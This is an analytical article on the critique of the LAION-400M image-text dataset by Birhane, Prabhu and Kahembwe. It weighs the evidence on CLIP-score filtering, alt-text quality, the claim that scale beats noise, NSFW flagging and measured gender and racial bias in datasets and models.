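# Emmanuel Kahembwe and co-authors' critique of CLIP filtering and scale-driven dataset building

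## What the 2021 paper examined

In October 2021, Abeba Birhane, Vinay Uday Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe published *Multimodal datasets: misogyny, pornography, and malignant stereotypes*, a paper about LAION-400M. This public dataset contains roughly 400 million images from the web, each paired with text assumed to describe it. Developers use such "multimodal" (image and text) datasets to train models that connect pictures with language, such as those that find or generate images from a typed description. The three researchers found pornography and racial and sexual stereotypes in LAION-400M, and they traced the problem to how its makers and others in the field build datasets. LAION's data is still widely used. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the LAION family as the most common open replacement for the private data behind OpenAI's CLIP,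 the model at the centre of this dispute.

Birhane and Prabhu contributed equally to the paper, and Kahembwe is its third author. According to Business Post's *Research finds AI training system filled with misogynistic, pornographic and racist data*, Birhane was then a PhD student in cognitive science at University College Dublin, Prabhu an independent researcher, and Kahembwe a researcher at the University of Edinburgh. In *Large image datasets* (2020), Birhane and Prabhu had already audited ImageNet, the labelled collection of over 14 million images that helped start the deep learning boom in computer vision. They also looked at Tiny Images, a set of 80 million thumbnails, some of them filed under racist and misogynistic slurs. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) and Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), both credit the audit with leading the makers of Tiny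 Images to withdraw it.

Kahembwe's background was in building models. *Lower Dimensional Kernels for Video Discriminators* (Kahembwe, 2019) dealt with neural networks that generate video. The online bibliography *Emmanuel Kahembwe* lists seven papers between 2017 and 2024, and the LAION paper is the only dataset audit among them. He later became chief executive of VDE UK, part of a European technical association, and joined expert groups on AI risk and AI incidents, according to the OECD's *Emmanuel Kahembwe* profile. The LAION paper's three authors did not say who wrote which argument, so its views belong to all of them.

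### From paid captions to web text

LAION-400M consists of image-text pairs, each an image with a piece of text that supposedly describes it. Researchers used to get such pairs by paying people to write the text. For *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), Chen, Fang and colleagues took photographs from the sharing site Flickr and hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks. Workers had to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, without including unimportant details, giving people proper names, or guessing what had happened before or would happen next. Most photographs got five captions, each from a different person. The project collected 1,026,459 captions, of which 413,915 covered the 82,783 training images.

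Captions of this sort are accurate but expensive, and by 2021 a million of them was no longer considered a lot. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced CLIP, called COCO "small by modern standards". The researchers considered using an existing set of 100 million Flickr photographs, but many of its "titles" were camera-generated file names, and only about 15 million photographs had a title or description in natural English. They instead collected 400 million pairs from public sources on the internet. They looked for text containing any of 500,000 search terms, mostly common words and Wikipedia article names, and took up to 20,000 pairs per term to keep any one subject from dominating. OpenAI did not release this dataset.

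The web supplies text for images mainly through alt-text, which a page's author attaches to an image in the page's code. Screen readers read it aloud to blind users, and browsers show it when the image fails to load. The alt-text for a photograph might be "brown dog running on a beach", but it might also be a product code or a string of terms meant to attract search engines, since web authors are not given the instructions that COCO's workers had. Alt-text can be collected in bulk without crawling the web, because Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, regularly publishes data from billions of web pages for anyone to download. LAION-400M was built from that archive and contains 413 million unique image-text pairs, almost exactly a thousand times the number of captions in COCO's training set.

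### How CLIP scores a pair

At that size nobody can read the captions to see whether they fit. LAION gave the job to CLIP.

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the two lists have the same length, so that one can compare an image directly with a sentence. The comparison is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. To compute it, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both embeddings:

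cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result lies between −1 and 1. Real CLIP embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a photograph of a dog has the embedding (3, 4), and the text "a dog on a beach" has the embedding (4, 3). Both have length 5. The products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, and 24 / 25 gives a similarity of 0.96. Now suppose that the text "spring sale, free delivery" has the embedding (−3, 4), also of length 5. The products add up to −9 + 16 = 7, and the similarity is 7 / 25, or 0.28. With a cut-off at 0.3, the pair with the dog caption stays and the pair with the advertisement goes. (The numbers are invented, and real scores for good captions run far below 0.96.)

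The embeddings mean something only because of how OpenAI trained the two networks. Radford and colleagues fed them batches of 32,768 real pairs. Any image in a batch could in principle belong to any text in it, which makes more than a billion possible pairings, and only 32,768 of these occurred on the web. Training adjusts both networks so that the similarity rises for the real pairings and falls for all the others. In effect each image faces a multiple-choice question with 32,768 answers. If s(i, j) is the similarity between image i and text j, and k is a scale factor that the model also learns, the penalty for image i is

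−log [ exp(k · s(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(k · s(i, j)) ]

which is small when the image's own text scores well above every other text in the batch. Each text faces the same question about the images, and the total penalty is the average over both.

Two features of this procedure affect everything LAION later did with CLIP. First, the penalty depends only on the differences between similarity scores in a batch, so adding 0.1 to every score would not change it. Training therefore attaches no meaning to any particular score, such as 0.3. Second, training treats whatever text accompanied an image online as the correct match, with no human labels for whether that text is accurate or fair. If people on the web habitually attach a certain kind of text to pictures of a certain group, training rewards CLIP for learning that habit.

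### How LAION built the dataset

LAION wanted researchers outside a few companies to be able to reproduce models such as CLIP and DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, observed that the largest known image-text datasets held between 400 million and about a billion pairs, and that their owners had released none of them. Open datasets held on the order of 10 million pairs, according to Schuhmann (2021) in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, the announcement that accompanied the release in August. OpenAI had published some versions of CLIP, but not its data or training code, and no version of DALL-E. As a proof of concept, Schuhmann and colleagues trained an open copy of DALL-E on about 7.2 million of their pairs and judged its samples to be of sufficient quality.

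LAION started with Common Crawl's metadata files, which list the links and image tags on each page without the page's full text. Its software picked out every image tag with alt-text and downloaded the image from its original address. It discarded pairs whose text had fewer than five characters or whose image file was under five kilobytes, along with duplicate combinations of address and text. It then used CLIP to compute the cosine similarity between the image and text embeddings of each remaining pair, and dropped every pair that scored below 0.3. The team had chosen this threshold by trying several values and checking how well the surviving texts fitted their images. Schuhmann noted that 0.28 or 0.29 had often seemed fine too.

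The software then used CLIP again, comparing each image with category words, some of them sexual, to label it as unlikely to be explicit, unsure, or NSFW ("not safe for work"). It deleted pairs from the last two groups if the text or the image also suggested children or animals, because such material might be illegal. Other explicit images stayed in the dataset with their label.

Building the dataset took few resources. Volunteers lent computers, and Schuhmann said they included friends and relatives "that did not know what they were helping with". At its fastest, the system added 25 million pairs a day, using a hundred processor cores for downloading and one consumer graphics card to run CLIP. At that rate the whole dataset would have taken under three weeks, but the crawl lasted a few months.

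A pipeline like this selects pairs mainly by CLIP score. LAION did not report how many candidates it rejected for LAION-400M, but figures exist for LAION-5B, its larger 2022 successor. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of CLIP filtering, puts the number of pairs before the filter at 50 billion, and the finished dataset has 5.85 billion, so the filter removed roughly seven out of eight pairs.

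For licensing reasons, LAION published a 50-gigabyte table of links and metadata instead of the images. The table gives each image's web address, text, CLIP score, size, NSFW label and any Creative Commons licence the software found. LAION also released a tool that downloads 100 million of the images in about 20 hours on one machine, along with the CLIP embeddings and a public search page. When a visitor types a word into the page, CLIP turns it into an embedding and the page shows the images with the closest embeddings.

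### What the authors found

When Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe used that search, harmless queries about women and nationalities, such as "aunty", "nun", "Indian" and "Korean", returned pornographic images. Other queries, such as "CEO" and "terrorist", returned stereotypes. Words for family members often appeared in the alt-text of explicit pictures. Some of the material depicted rape, and some of the text contained ethnic slurs.

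Searches of this kind show that the images are in the dataset but not how common they are, because a search page returns the closest matches from 400 million candidates, however rare those matches may be. LAION's team checked 3,456 pairs by hand and, according to the counts in Schuhmann's announcement, found 12 explicit ones, about 0.35 per cent. If that sample was representative, the full dataset contained roughly 1.4 million. LAION could therefore correctly put the share below one per cent even though the authors kept finding explicit images. The search also ranks images by CLIP's own associations, so when "Korean" brings up pornography, the result depends partly on what LAION collected and partly on how CLIP associates the word with images. The authors treated the results as evidence against both the dataset and CLIP, which seems right because LAION had also used CLIP to choose which pairs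 to include.

### The three disputes

The paper divides how a multimodal dataset is built into motive, source and filter. For LAION-400M, the motive was to build an open dataset as large as the private ones, the source was Common Crawl with its alt-text, and the filter was the CLIP score. The authors object to choices in all three, and to the terms on which LAION released the dataset.

Many dataset builders, including the Google team behind a model called ALIGN, hold that a large enough dataset makes up for "noise", their term for captions that do not describe their images, because the good captions outweigh the bad. Kahembwe and the other authors regard this as an excuse for skipping careful selection. An explicit photograph with an accurate, explicit caption also doesn't count as noise under this definition, and a larger crawl from the same source will bring in more of them.

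Kahembwe and his co-authors also object to using CLIP as the filter. They argue that it has documented biases about race and gender, that OpenAI did not intend it for this use, and that a fixed threshold can discard a fair description of a person while keeping an insulting one. The dataset's builders still have a strong practical case for using CLIP, because nobody can pay people to judge 50 billion pairs and CLIP can score them cheaply.

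The last dispute is over responsibility. LAION released its dataset with a warning that it was uncurated and meant for research, and left questions of copyright and unwanted content largely to users. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe argue that whoever releases a dataset is responsible for its licence, and that the people pictured, who never consented, have claims of their own. They praise LAION for letting others see the kind of data that large companies keep private, and urge it to keep the dataset available to researchers under a more restrictive licence.

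## Whether more data makes up for poor captions

The best evidence for the belief that size makes up for bad captions came from Google's ALIGN, which works much like CLIP. In *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained it on 1.8 billion images with their English alt-text. They collected these pairs using the method for Conceptual Captions, an earlier dataset of about 3 million pairs, but skipped most of the cleaning.

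The makers of Conceptual Captions had cleaned their data severely. According to Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, the image filters, which included detectors for pornography and profanity, discarded more than 65 per cent of the candidates. The makers also analysed the grammar and sentiment of each text. They used a vision model to label each image, compared the labels with the text, and discarded 60 per cent of the pairs that reached this step.

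Jia and colleagues replaced the text checks with simple counting rules. They dropped any text shared by more than ten images, such as "1920x1080" or "alt_img", any text with very rare words, and any text shorter than three words or longer than twenty. None of these rules tests whether a text describes its image. They kept one of the older safeguards, the removal of pornographic images.

ALIGN scored higher than CLIP, whose makers had selected their pairs more carefully. Without using any of ImageNet's training images, ALIGN classified 76.4 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 76.2 per cent for CLIP. Given a caption from COCO, it ranked the right photograph first 45.6 per cent of the time, compared with 37.8 per cent for CLIP.

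### What the cleaning was worth

Jia and colleagues also measured the trade-off between data quality and quantity by training the same model on the 3 million cleaned pairs of Conceptual Captions and on random samples of their own noisy data. The table gives the percentage of COCO images for which the model ranked a correct caption first, the percentage of captions for which it ranked the correct image first, and its score for recognising objects in ImageNet.

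| Training data | Image to text | Text to image | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million cleaned pairs | 18.9 | 15.5 | 48.7 |
| 3 million noisy pairs | 8.1 | 6.3 | 41.3 |
| 6 million noisy pairs | 15.8 | 11.9 | 47.9 |
| 12 million noisy pairs | 23.8 | 17.5 | 51.4 |

The cleaned data gives much better results than the same amount of noisy data, but four times as much noisy data beats it on every measure. Interpolating between the image-to-text scores suggests that roughly 8 million noisy pairs would match the 3 million cleaned ones. If that ratio held generally, a filter that kept fewer than three pairs in eight would hurt a model more than it helped. The Conceptual Captions filter that compares images with texts kept four in ten, and the other filters removed more. Skipping the cleaning looks sensible for someone who can collect data from the whole web.

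The ratio may not hold at larger sizes, though. When the team went from a tenth of ALIGN's data to all of it, the same model's image-to-text score rose only 3.4 points, from 52.0 to 55.4, whereas each doubling at the small end of the scale had added about eight. The experiment also didn't include a large cleaned dataset, so it doesn't show whether a billion carefully cleaned pairs would work better than a billion noisy ones.

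All three scores measure accuracy, so a model could improve on every one of them while learning to attach slurs to photographs of people. Jia and colleagues warned at the end of their paper that harmful alt-text could reinforce harm and that web data might need rebalancing to avoid reinforcing stereotypes. They wanted further analysis of the data and the model before anyone used ALIGN in practice.

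### Which errors average out

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe doubt the dataset builders' belief, which they call "scale beats noise", that wrong captions will average out. The builders are right about some errors, because captions that are wrong in different ways can average out as the dataset grows, but adding more captions that are wrong in the same way only repeats the error.

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that 30 per cent of the captions for pictures of some group of people are wrong. In dataset A the errors are accidents, and each wrong caption is one of 1,000 unrelated phrases, all equally likely. Any one of these phrases then has a true share of 0.03 per cent. In dataset B every wrong caption repeats the same stereotype, whose true share is 30 per cent. If a phrase has a true share p, its share in a random sample of n pictures will be about

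p ± √( p(1 − p) / n )

where the second term is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

| Pictures in the sample | One accidental phrase (A) | The stereotype (B) | Stereotyped captions (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03% ± 0.17 | 30% ± 4.6 | about 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% ± 0.017 | 30% ± 0.46 | about 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03% ± 0.0017 | 30% ± 0.046 | about 300,000 |

With only 100 pictures, accidents matter. If "spring sale" turns up once, it makes up 1 per cent of the captions, more than thirty times its true share, and a model might learn something from the coincidence. With a million pictures the phrase sinks to 0.03 per cent, against 70 per cent for the correct descriptions. This is the averaging out that the builders rely on. In dataset B the same growth leaves the stereotype at 30 per cent and shrinks only the fluctuation around it, so a model trained on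 more data gets a more reliable estimate of the stereotype. (The calculation assumes that the new pictures come from the same sort of pages as the old ones.)

### What is wrong with alt-text

The critics have good reason to think that alt-text at least partly resembles dataset B. Site owners who write it for search engines tend to use the same popular terms. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe found explicit pictures with family words in their alt-text, and also harmless pictures with sexual search terms in theirs.

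They also searched LAION-400M's texts for three words and checked how many of the matching entries had a sexual term in the text or web address. The share was 34 per cent for "Desi", a word for people and things of South Asian origin, 28 per cent for "Latina" and 16 per cent for "nun". These figures are probably too high, because the list of sexual terms included "adult" and "hot", and a plain string search for "hot" may also match "photo" and "hotel". They gave no figure for a neutral word such as "dog", which would have shown how many of the matches were false. Still, false matches should affect all three words to a similar degree, so they probably don't explain why the share for "Desi" was twice that for "nun".

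They claim, without enough evidence, that most downloadable images with alt-text are pornographic. They give no count, and LAION's own manual check had found explicit images in about 0.35 per cent of its image-text pairs.

To show how common alt-text was, the authors relied on older surveys. A 2006 survey put coverage on high-traffic websites at about half, and a 2019 survey found alt-text in 0.1 per cent of 9.2 million tweets. Newer figures come from WebAIM, an accessibility organisation that automatically tests the home pages of a million popular websites every year. The share of images with no alt-text fell from 33.6 per cent (WebAIM, 2019) to 26 per cent (WebAIM, 2021) and then to 18.5 per cent (WebAIM, 2025).

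Wissiak reports in *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report* that 53.1 per cent of home pages in the 2026 edition still had images without alt-text. Of the alt-text present, 10.8 per cent was questionable or repetitive, down from 16.8 per cent in 2019. This means it was a file name, a word like "image", or a copy of the text next to it. Lancaster and Cutmore (2026) report in *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* that more than one in four images had missing, questionable or repetitive alt-text.

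Alt-text on popular home pages has improved since the critique, but mostly in ways that matter little to this dispute. An image without alt-text never enters a dataset like LAION's, so it can't mislead a model. Alt-text that is only a file name or the word "image" is the kind of noise that averages out in a large dataset, and ALIGN's counting rules already remove much of it. WebAIM's software does not check whether a fluent caption is false, sexualised or insulting.

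### From ten billion pairs to a hundred billion

The best test of size alone came four years later, from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web and drew a random tenth of them as a comparison set, so both sets had the same mix of content. Each model was trained on 100 billion examples, which meant ten passes through the smaller set, so the computing effort was also the same.

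The extra data made no significant difference on the usual benchmarks, such as ImageNet and COCO, which the authors call Western-centric. The p-value was 0.9, meaning that if dataset size had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 90 per cent of the time. On tests of cultural diversity, they found clear gains, with a p-value of 0.002. In one such test, the model has to identify where photographs come from, using Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from around the world. A mid-sized model got 35.9 per cent right after training on 10 billion pairs and 41.7 per cent after training on 100 billion.

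A larger dataset contains more examples of rare subjects, which is a real argument for scale and a different one from ALIGN's. Their share of the data stays the same, but a model needs a certain number of examples to learn anything at all. Pages in Maori made up 0.001 per cent of the data, which is about 100,000 pairs out of 10 billion, or a million out of 100 billion.

More data also failed to reduce gender stereotyping in tests by Wang and colleagues. They showed their models random ImageNet pictures and checked whether each model matched them more closely to the label "Male" or "Female". The models matched about 85 per cent of the pictures to "Male", whatever the size of the dataset. For the largest model, the figure was 85.0 per cent with 10 billion image-text pairs and 86.6 per cent with 100 billion. The team also tested pairs of occupations, such as "secretary" and "manager", on photographs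 of men and women, and again found that more data did not reduce bias.

The authors do report an improvement in a third measure of fairness, the gap in accuracy between photographs from richer and poorer homes, or from different regions of the world. The gap narrowed by 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points in five of six comparisons and widened in the sixth. More data may therefore help a model recognise poorer people's belongings a little better without changing what it associates with men and women.

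Changing the mix of training data had a clearer effect. When the team raised each of seven rare languages to 1 per cent of the training examples, results in those languages improved markedly, and results in common languages fell only slightly. This fits the toy calculation, in which a share changes only if someone changes the data that goes in.

The experiment has little bearing on the worst material in LAION-400M. Wang and colleagues used Google's SafeSearch detector to remove harmful images before training, so they did not test whether a larger dataset dilutes the effect of pornography or depictions of violence.

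### Hateful text in a larger dataset

LAION's growth offers a less clean test, but one that includes harmful material. In 2023, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues compared the alt-text of LAION-400M with that of LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, in *Into the LAION's Den*. Kahembwe was not a co-author. They sampled 3.2 million texts from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger, and used a classifier to score each text from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. They flagged a text if any of its scores exceeded 0.5.

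The classifier flagged 0.298 per cent of the texts from LAION-400M and 0.344 per cent of those from LAION-2B-en, or about 30 and 34 texts in every 10,000. Kahembwe and co-authors describe this as an increase of about 12 per cent, a cautious figure because it compares the top of the first confidence interval with the bottom of the second. Comparing the two rates directly gives 15 per cent. Because the dataset had also grown so much, the estimated total rose from 1.2 million flagged texts to around 8 million.

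The authors conclude that scale makes hateful content worse. I would make a narrower claim, since size was not the only thing that changed. LAION had also lowered its CLIP threshold from 0.3 to 0.28, letting in pairs it would previously have rejected. The authors mention this and suggest another possible cause, that the larger crawl drew on poorer parts of Common Crawl. Adding more data from the same source through the same filter should leave the share of hateful content about the same. The comparison does show that LAION's text didn't get cleaner as the dataset grew.

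The comparison also rests on a single classifier. In one of the authors' examples, the classifier gave a hatefulness score of 0.902 to a headline claiming that Biden's spending will go to "illegal immigrants". Some readers would call that hostile politics, not hate speech. The authors ask others to repeat the comparison with different tools.

They also compared the text accompanying explicit and other images in LAION-2B-en, which comes with a score for how likely each image is to be explicit. Among images above LAION's suggested cut-off, 6.25 per cent had text that the classifier rated as probably hateful, compared with 0.24 per cent below it. Removing explicit images, as ALIGN did, therefore removes the images most often paired with hateful text, but leaves the hateful text that accompanies ordinary pictures.

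### How far biased data explains biased models

A skew in the data matters most if models pick it up. To measure whether they do, in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find and label about 200 million people in the dataset's images. The labels record each person's apparent gender and race or ethnicity, which may differ from how that person identifies. Men made up about 42 per cent of the detected people and women 35 per cent, with the rest unclear or mixed.

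The team then looked at images whose alt-text contained any of 63 words related to crime. Relative to the whole dataset, men were overrepresented in these images by 57 per cent, people perceived as Black by 51 per cent, and people perceived as Middle Eastern by 206 per cent. People perceived as white were underrepresented by 22 per cent.

For gender, the team could compare the data directly with the models. They took 2,261 words for social roles and occupations, and for each word calculated what share of the matching images showed women, leaving out images that showed both sexes. They then measured how strongly CLIP models trained on LAION-400M associated the same word with women or men:

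bias = (mean CLIP score with images of women − mean CLIP score with images of men) / standard deviation of all these scores

A straight line fitted to the results accounted for 57 to 71 per cent of the variation in the models' bias, depending on which photographs the team used for the test. For two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, trained on parts of LAION-5B, the figure was about 64 per cent. The authors summarise these figures as 60 to 70 per cent of gender bias.

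The percentage describes differences between words. If the data pairs one occupation with women more often than another, the model usually does too, and a simple count predicts most of the difference. This is a correlation, and the team did not retrain a model on altered data to test whether its bias changed. However, the CLIP models had learned only from LAION-400M, so it is hard to see where else most of their associations could have come from. The researchers suggest that the rest of the difference may come from indirect links between words, or from training that amplifies what is in the data. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred often enough with people who were not white.

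These findings expose a weakness in treating poor captions as noise. A photograph of a male plumber captioned "plumber" contains no error. But if most of the plumbers in a dataset are men, a model trained on it will learn to associate plumbing with men even if every caption is accurate. Correct captions elsewhere in the dataset can't average this association out, because they produce it.

### Captions written by a model

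If alt-text is the problem, one remedy is to have a model write a new caption for each image. Girrbach and colleagues did this for the people they had detected. They drew a red frame around each person and had InternVL3, an open model that takes both images and text, describe the person inside it. They chose InternVL3 after using another model, GPT-5.1, to compare captions for 500 people. GPT-5.1 rated InternVL3's captions above those of each alternative between 58 and 76 per cent of the time.

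The new captions describe clothes, posture and surroundings in full sentences. The team found few crime-related words in them and a positive tone overall. This addresses much of what the critics disliked about alt-text, because a caption based on the picture is unlikely to contain a product code or a string of sexual search terms. It may also omit facts that only the page's author knew, such as who the person is or where the photograph was taken.

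New captions do much less about the skew. When Girrbach and colleagues searched them for typical topics, they found firearms and the military among those most strongly linked to men perceived as Middle Eastern. For women perceived as white, the list included beauty pageants, pregnancy and flowers. The captioning model took these topics from the pictures, not from insulting alt-text, so even neutral captions reproduce the skew in the pictures.

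The team used the captions for analysis, not to train a model, so their work doesn't measure how much bias would remain after such training. Using one model to write all the captions also carries a greater risk of systematic error than using alt-text. Millions of people write alt-text, and many of their mistakes are unrelated, but any tendency of a single model will recur throughout the dataset, and adding more images will not average it out.

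## Whether a CLIP score can decide what to keep

The practical case for CLIP filtering is that there are too many pairs to check by hand. At one second per pair, one person working eight hours every day would need more than 4,700 years to get through the 50 billion candidates for LAION-5B. LAION also had some evidence that CLIP filters well. The team set the threshold of 0.3 by human judgement, and it found only three bad captions (0.09 per cent) when it checked 3,456 pairs from LAION-400M. Schuhmann called the matching excellent. However, the team checked only pairs that had passed the filter, so the result can't show how many good captions CLIP rejected.

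In DataComp, a benchmark for dataset building, researchers compete to design filters for the same pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, called CommonPool. According to *Who's in and who's out?*, the organisers tried many filters of their own, and the best one included CLIP filtering. They ranked filters by how well models trained on the selected data scored on a set of tests such as ImageNet.

Besides their objections about bias, intended use and the fixed threshold, Birhane and colleagues argue that using CLIP to choose data for CLIP-like models is circular.

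### The biases CLIP brings with it

As evidence of bias, the critics cite OpenAI's own tests. They write that CLIP had about a 14 per cent chance of labelling a picture of a Black person as an animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal or suspicious person. OpenAI did report that figure, but only for the four non-human labels.

In the test, Radford and colleagues gave CLIP 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a collection of face photographs balanced by age, gender and race. CLIP had to choose one of 21 labels for each picture. These were the seven above and 14 neutral combinations of race and gender. The table shows the percentage of pictures that CLIP gave a non-human or crime-related label, and the last column adds the two.

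| FairFace group | Non-human | Crime-related | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4 | 16.4 | 30.8 |
| White | 5.5 | 24.9 | 30.4 |
| Indian | 7.6 | 24.4 | 32.0 |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0 | 19.7 | 21.7 |
| Latino | 3.7 | 10.8 | 14.5 |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| East Asian | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The correct figure for Black faces is therefore about 31 per cent for the seven labels that the critics list. But the figure for white faces is almost the same, because CLIP gave crime-related labels to white faces more often than to Black faces. The bias against Black people lies in the non-human labels, which CLIP gave to Black faces nearly twice as often as to faces of any other group.

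The results also depended heavily on the list of labels. When the researchers added "child" to it, the share of three- to nine-year-olds with a non-human or crime-related label fell from 35.0 to 4.3 per cent.

A CLIP filter scores the text that came with each image rather than choosing between labels, so CLIP's bias affects the dataset only if it lifts an insulting caption over the threshold or pushes a fair one below it. The FairFace test makes both effects plausible but doesn't measure them.

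### Circularity and the model card

The critics describe using CLIP to select training data for CLIP-like models as "data-incest". If CLIP never learned to connect some kind of image with its proper description, it will give such pairs low scores. The filter will then remove them, and a model trained on the remaining data will end up with the same gap.

LAION could reply that it wanted to reproduce CLIP, so it intended its dataset to bear some resemblance to CLIP's training data. Nobody can measure how close the resemblance is, because OpenAI has not released that data. *Who's in and who's out?* also cites research in which a more accurate CLIP did not always make a better filter, so recognising images and choosing training data seem to be different abilities.

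Indirect evidence suggests that selecting by CLIP score reduces variety. In *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) picked subsets of computer-generated images for training image classifiers. Selection by CLIP score did so poorly that they left it off their main graph. They think methods that only reward a close match tend to pick repetitive images. However, checking for a match is more useful for images from the web, where captions are much worse.

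The objection about intended use rests on CLIP's model card, in which OpenAI describes what the model is for. In the passages that Birhane and colleagues quote, OpenAI names AI researchers as the main users and says that any deployed use, commercial or not, is out of scope. It also advises against uses such as image search unless someone has first tested CLIP thoroughly on a fixed set of categories, because its performance varies with the categories.

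A research dataset isn't obviously a deployed use, and LAION had warned against using its data in real products. But *Who's in and who's out?* points out that developers later trained Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, image generators with tens of millions of users each, on CLIP-filtered data. OpenAI's reason for caution matters more than its intentions, which don't settle whether the filter works. Web captions are far from a fixed set of categories, and LAION's published check covered only a few thousand pairs.

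### What a fixed threshold lets through

To show how LAION's threshold of 0.3 can go wrong, the critics wrote two captions for a portrait of Eileen Collins, an American astronaut who piloted the space shuttle in 1995, and had CLIP score them. The first accurately called the picture a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag, and scored 0.28. The second described "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" with the flag, and scored 0.31. The filter would therefore discard the accurate caption and keep the sexist one.

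The critics attribute this to gender bias in CLIP, but the captions differ in more than one way. The second also mentions the smile and the orange jumpsuit, both visible in the picture, and these details may have raised its score. A fairer test would change a single word, comparing "a smiling astronaut in an orange jumpsuit" with "a smiling homemaker in an orange jumpsuit". ("Homemaker" works better than "housewife", which correctly indicates that the person is a woman and could gain points for that.) The same two captions should then be scored on a portrait of a male astronaut in the same suit. If s is the CLIP score, the bias is

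[s(woman, homemaker) − s(woman, astronaut)] − [s(man, homemaker) − s(man, astronaut)]

Suppose the woman's portrait scores 0.29 with "homemaker" and 0.30 with "astronaut", and the man's scores 0.24 and 0.31. (These numbers are invented.) The wrong word, "homemaker", lowers the woman's score by 0.01 and the man's by 0.07, so the result is −0.01 + 0.07 = 0.06. Without gender bias, the result would be close to zero, at least on average over many portraits.

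The critics' other example has a similar flaw. A factual caption for Barack Obama's official portrait scored below 0.3, while one calling him an illegal president born in Kenya scored above 0.3. The factual caption mentioned only "a former president", which fits dozens of men, whereas "Kenya" probably occurs near Obama's name on many web pages. The filter would still let the false caption into the dataset. However, the critics invented the captions in both examples, so they show how the filter would treat such captions but not how often such captions reach it.

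The critics' claim that 0.3 is arbitrary is better supported. They reran a demonstration that OpenAI had published with CLIP and found that accurate captions for ordinary sample photographs scored below 0.3. The scale also differs between versions of CLIP. DataComp's threshold for keeping the top 30 per cent of CommonPool is 0.281 with one version and 0.243 with another, so a score of 0.26 passes only with the second.

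A lower threshold would keep more of the accurate captions, but it would not remove the offensive ones that already pass. A higher threshold may remove some stereotypes. Radford and colleagues had CLIP assign probabilities to 300 occupations for photographs of members of the US Congress. With a minimum probability of 0.5 per cent, the labels included "nanny" and "housekeeper" for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. At 4 per cent, the leading labels for both were words like "lawmaker". These were probabilities within a list, not raw CLIP scores, so the result may not apply to LAION's filter.

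### How well CLIP flags explicit images

LAION also relied on CLIP for its NSFW flag, which marks images that may be explicit. The critics tested the flag on entries they had found by searching for single words. Of the 34,516 entries with "Desi" in their text, 11,782 also had a sexual term in the text or web address. LAION's software had flagged only 164 of these, or 1.4 per cent, as NSFW. It had marked 2,291 as unsure and 9,327 as unlikely to be explicit. The flagged share was higher for "Latina" (8.6 per cent) and "nun" (9.9 per cent).

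These figures overstate the flag's failures. The flag is based only on the image, so CLIP was right not to flag harmless images whose text contained sexual search terms.

The count of 11,782 is also doubtful, since the search for "hot" may have matched "photo", a common word in image addresses. The critics probably searched for "Desi" more strictly, because a search that matched those letters inside other words would have picked up "Design", which must occur in far more than 34,516 of 414 million web texts. They don't mention doing the same for "hot".

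LAION's own hand check is better evidence because people looked at the images. The flag caught four of the 12 explicit images in the sample and wrongly flagged 73 harmless ones. Schuhmann had described the flag as cautious, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer explicit images, and suggested removing flagged entries to get a "safe" subset. If the sample was representative, that subset would still contain almost a million explicit images. Twelve images are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, but they don't support the idea that the flag made the dataset safe.

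### Which pairs the filter removes

The critics had no unfiltered version of LAION-400M, so they couldn't measure what CLIP had removed. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Rachel Hong and three co-authors measured this for CommonPool. They took a small version with 12.8 million pairs, scored each pair with CLIP and kept the top 30 per cent, as DataComp had done. They then calculated each group's pass rate, the share of its pairs that were kept. CommonPool doesn't record who appears in a picture, so the team inferred this from words in the text and from face-analysis software.

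| Pairs | Kept | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 70% |
| English text | 48% | 52% |
| Text with "woman" or "women" | 61% | 39% |
| Faces grouped as male | 28% | 72% |
| Faces grouped as female | 25% | 75% |
| Faces grouped as Black men | 35% | 65% |
| Faces grouped as Black women | 29% | 71% |

English text passed the CLIP filter so often that its share of the data rose from 35.5 per cent to about 57 per cent. This is unsurprising because CLIP had learned mainly from English text, but it makes CLIP a poor filter for a multilingual dataset. Websites from Western countries also passed more often than others. This gap shrank when the team looked only at English text, but remained in some comparisons.

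Texts with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed the CLIP filter much less often than those with other identity words. Among pictures with a single face, Amazon's face-analysis software found 42 per cent more men than women before filtering and 64 per cent more afterwards. The filter removed pictures of older women and younger men at the highest rates. The results for race fit the critics' account less well, since faces grouped as Asian had the lowest pass rate, followed by white, Latino and Black faces.

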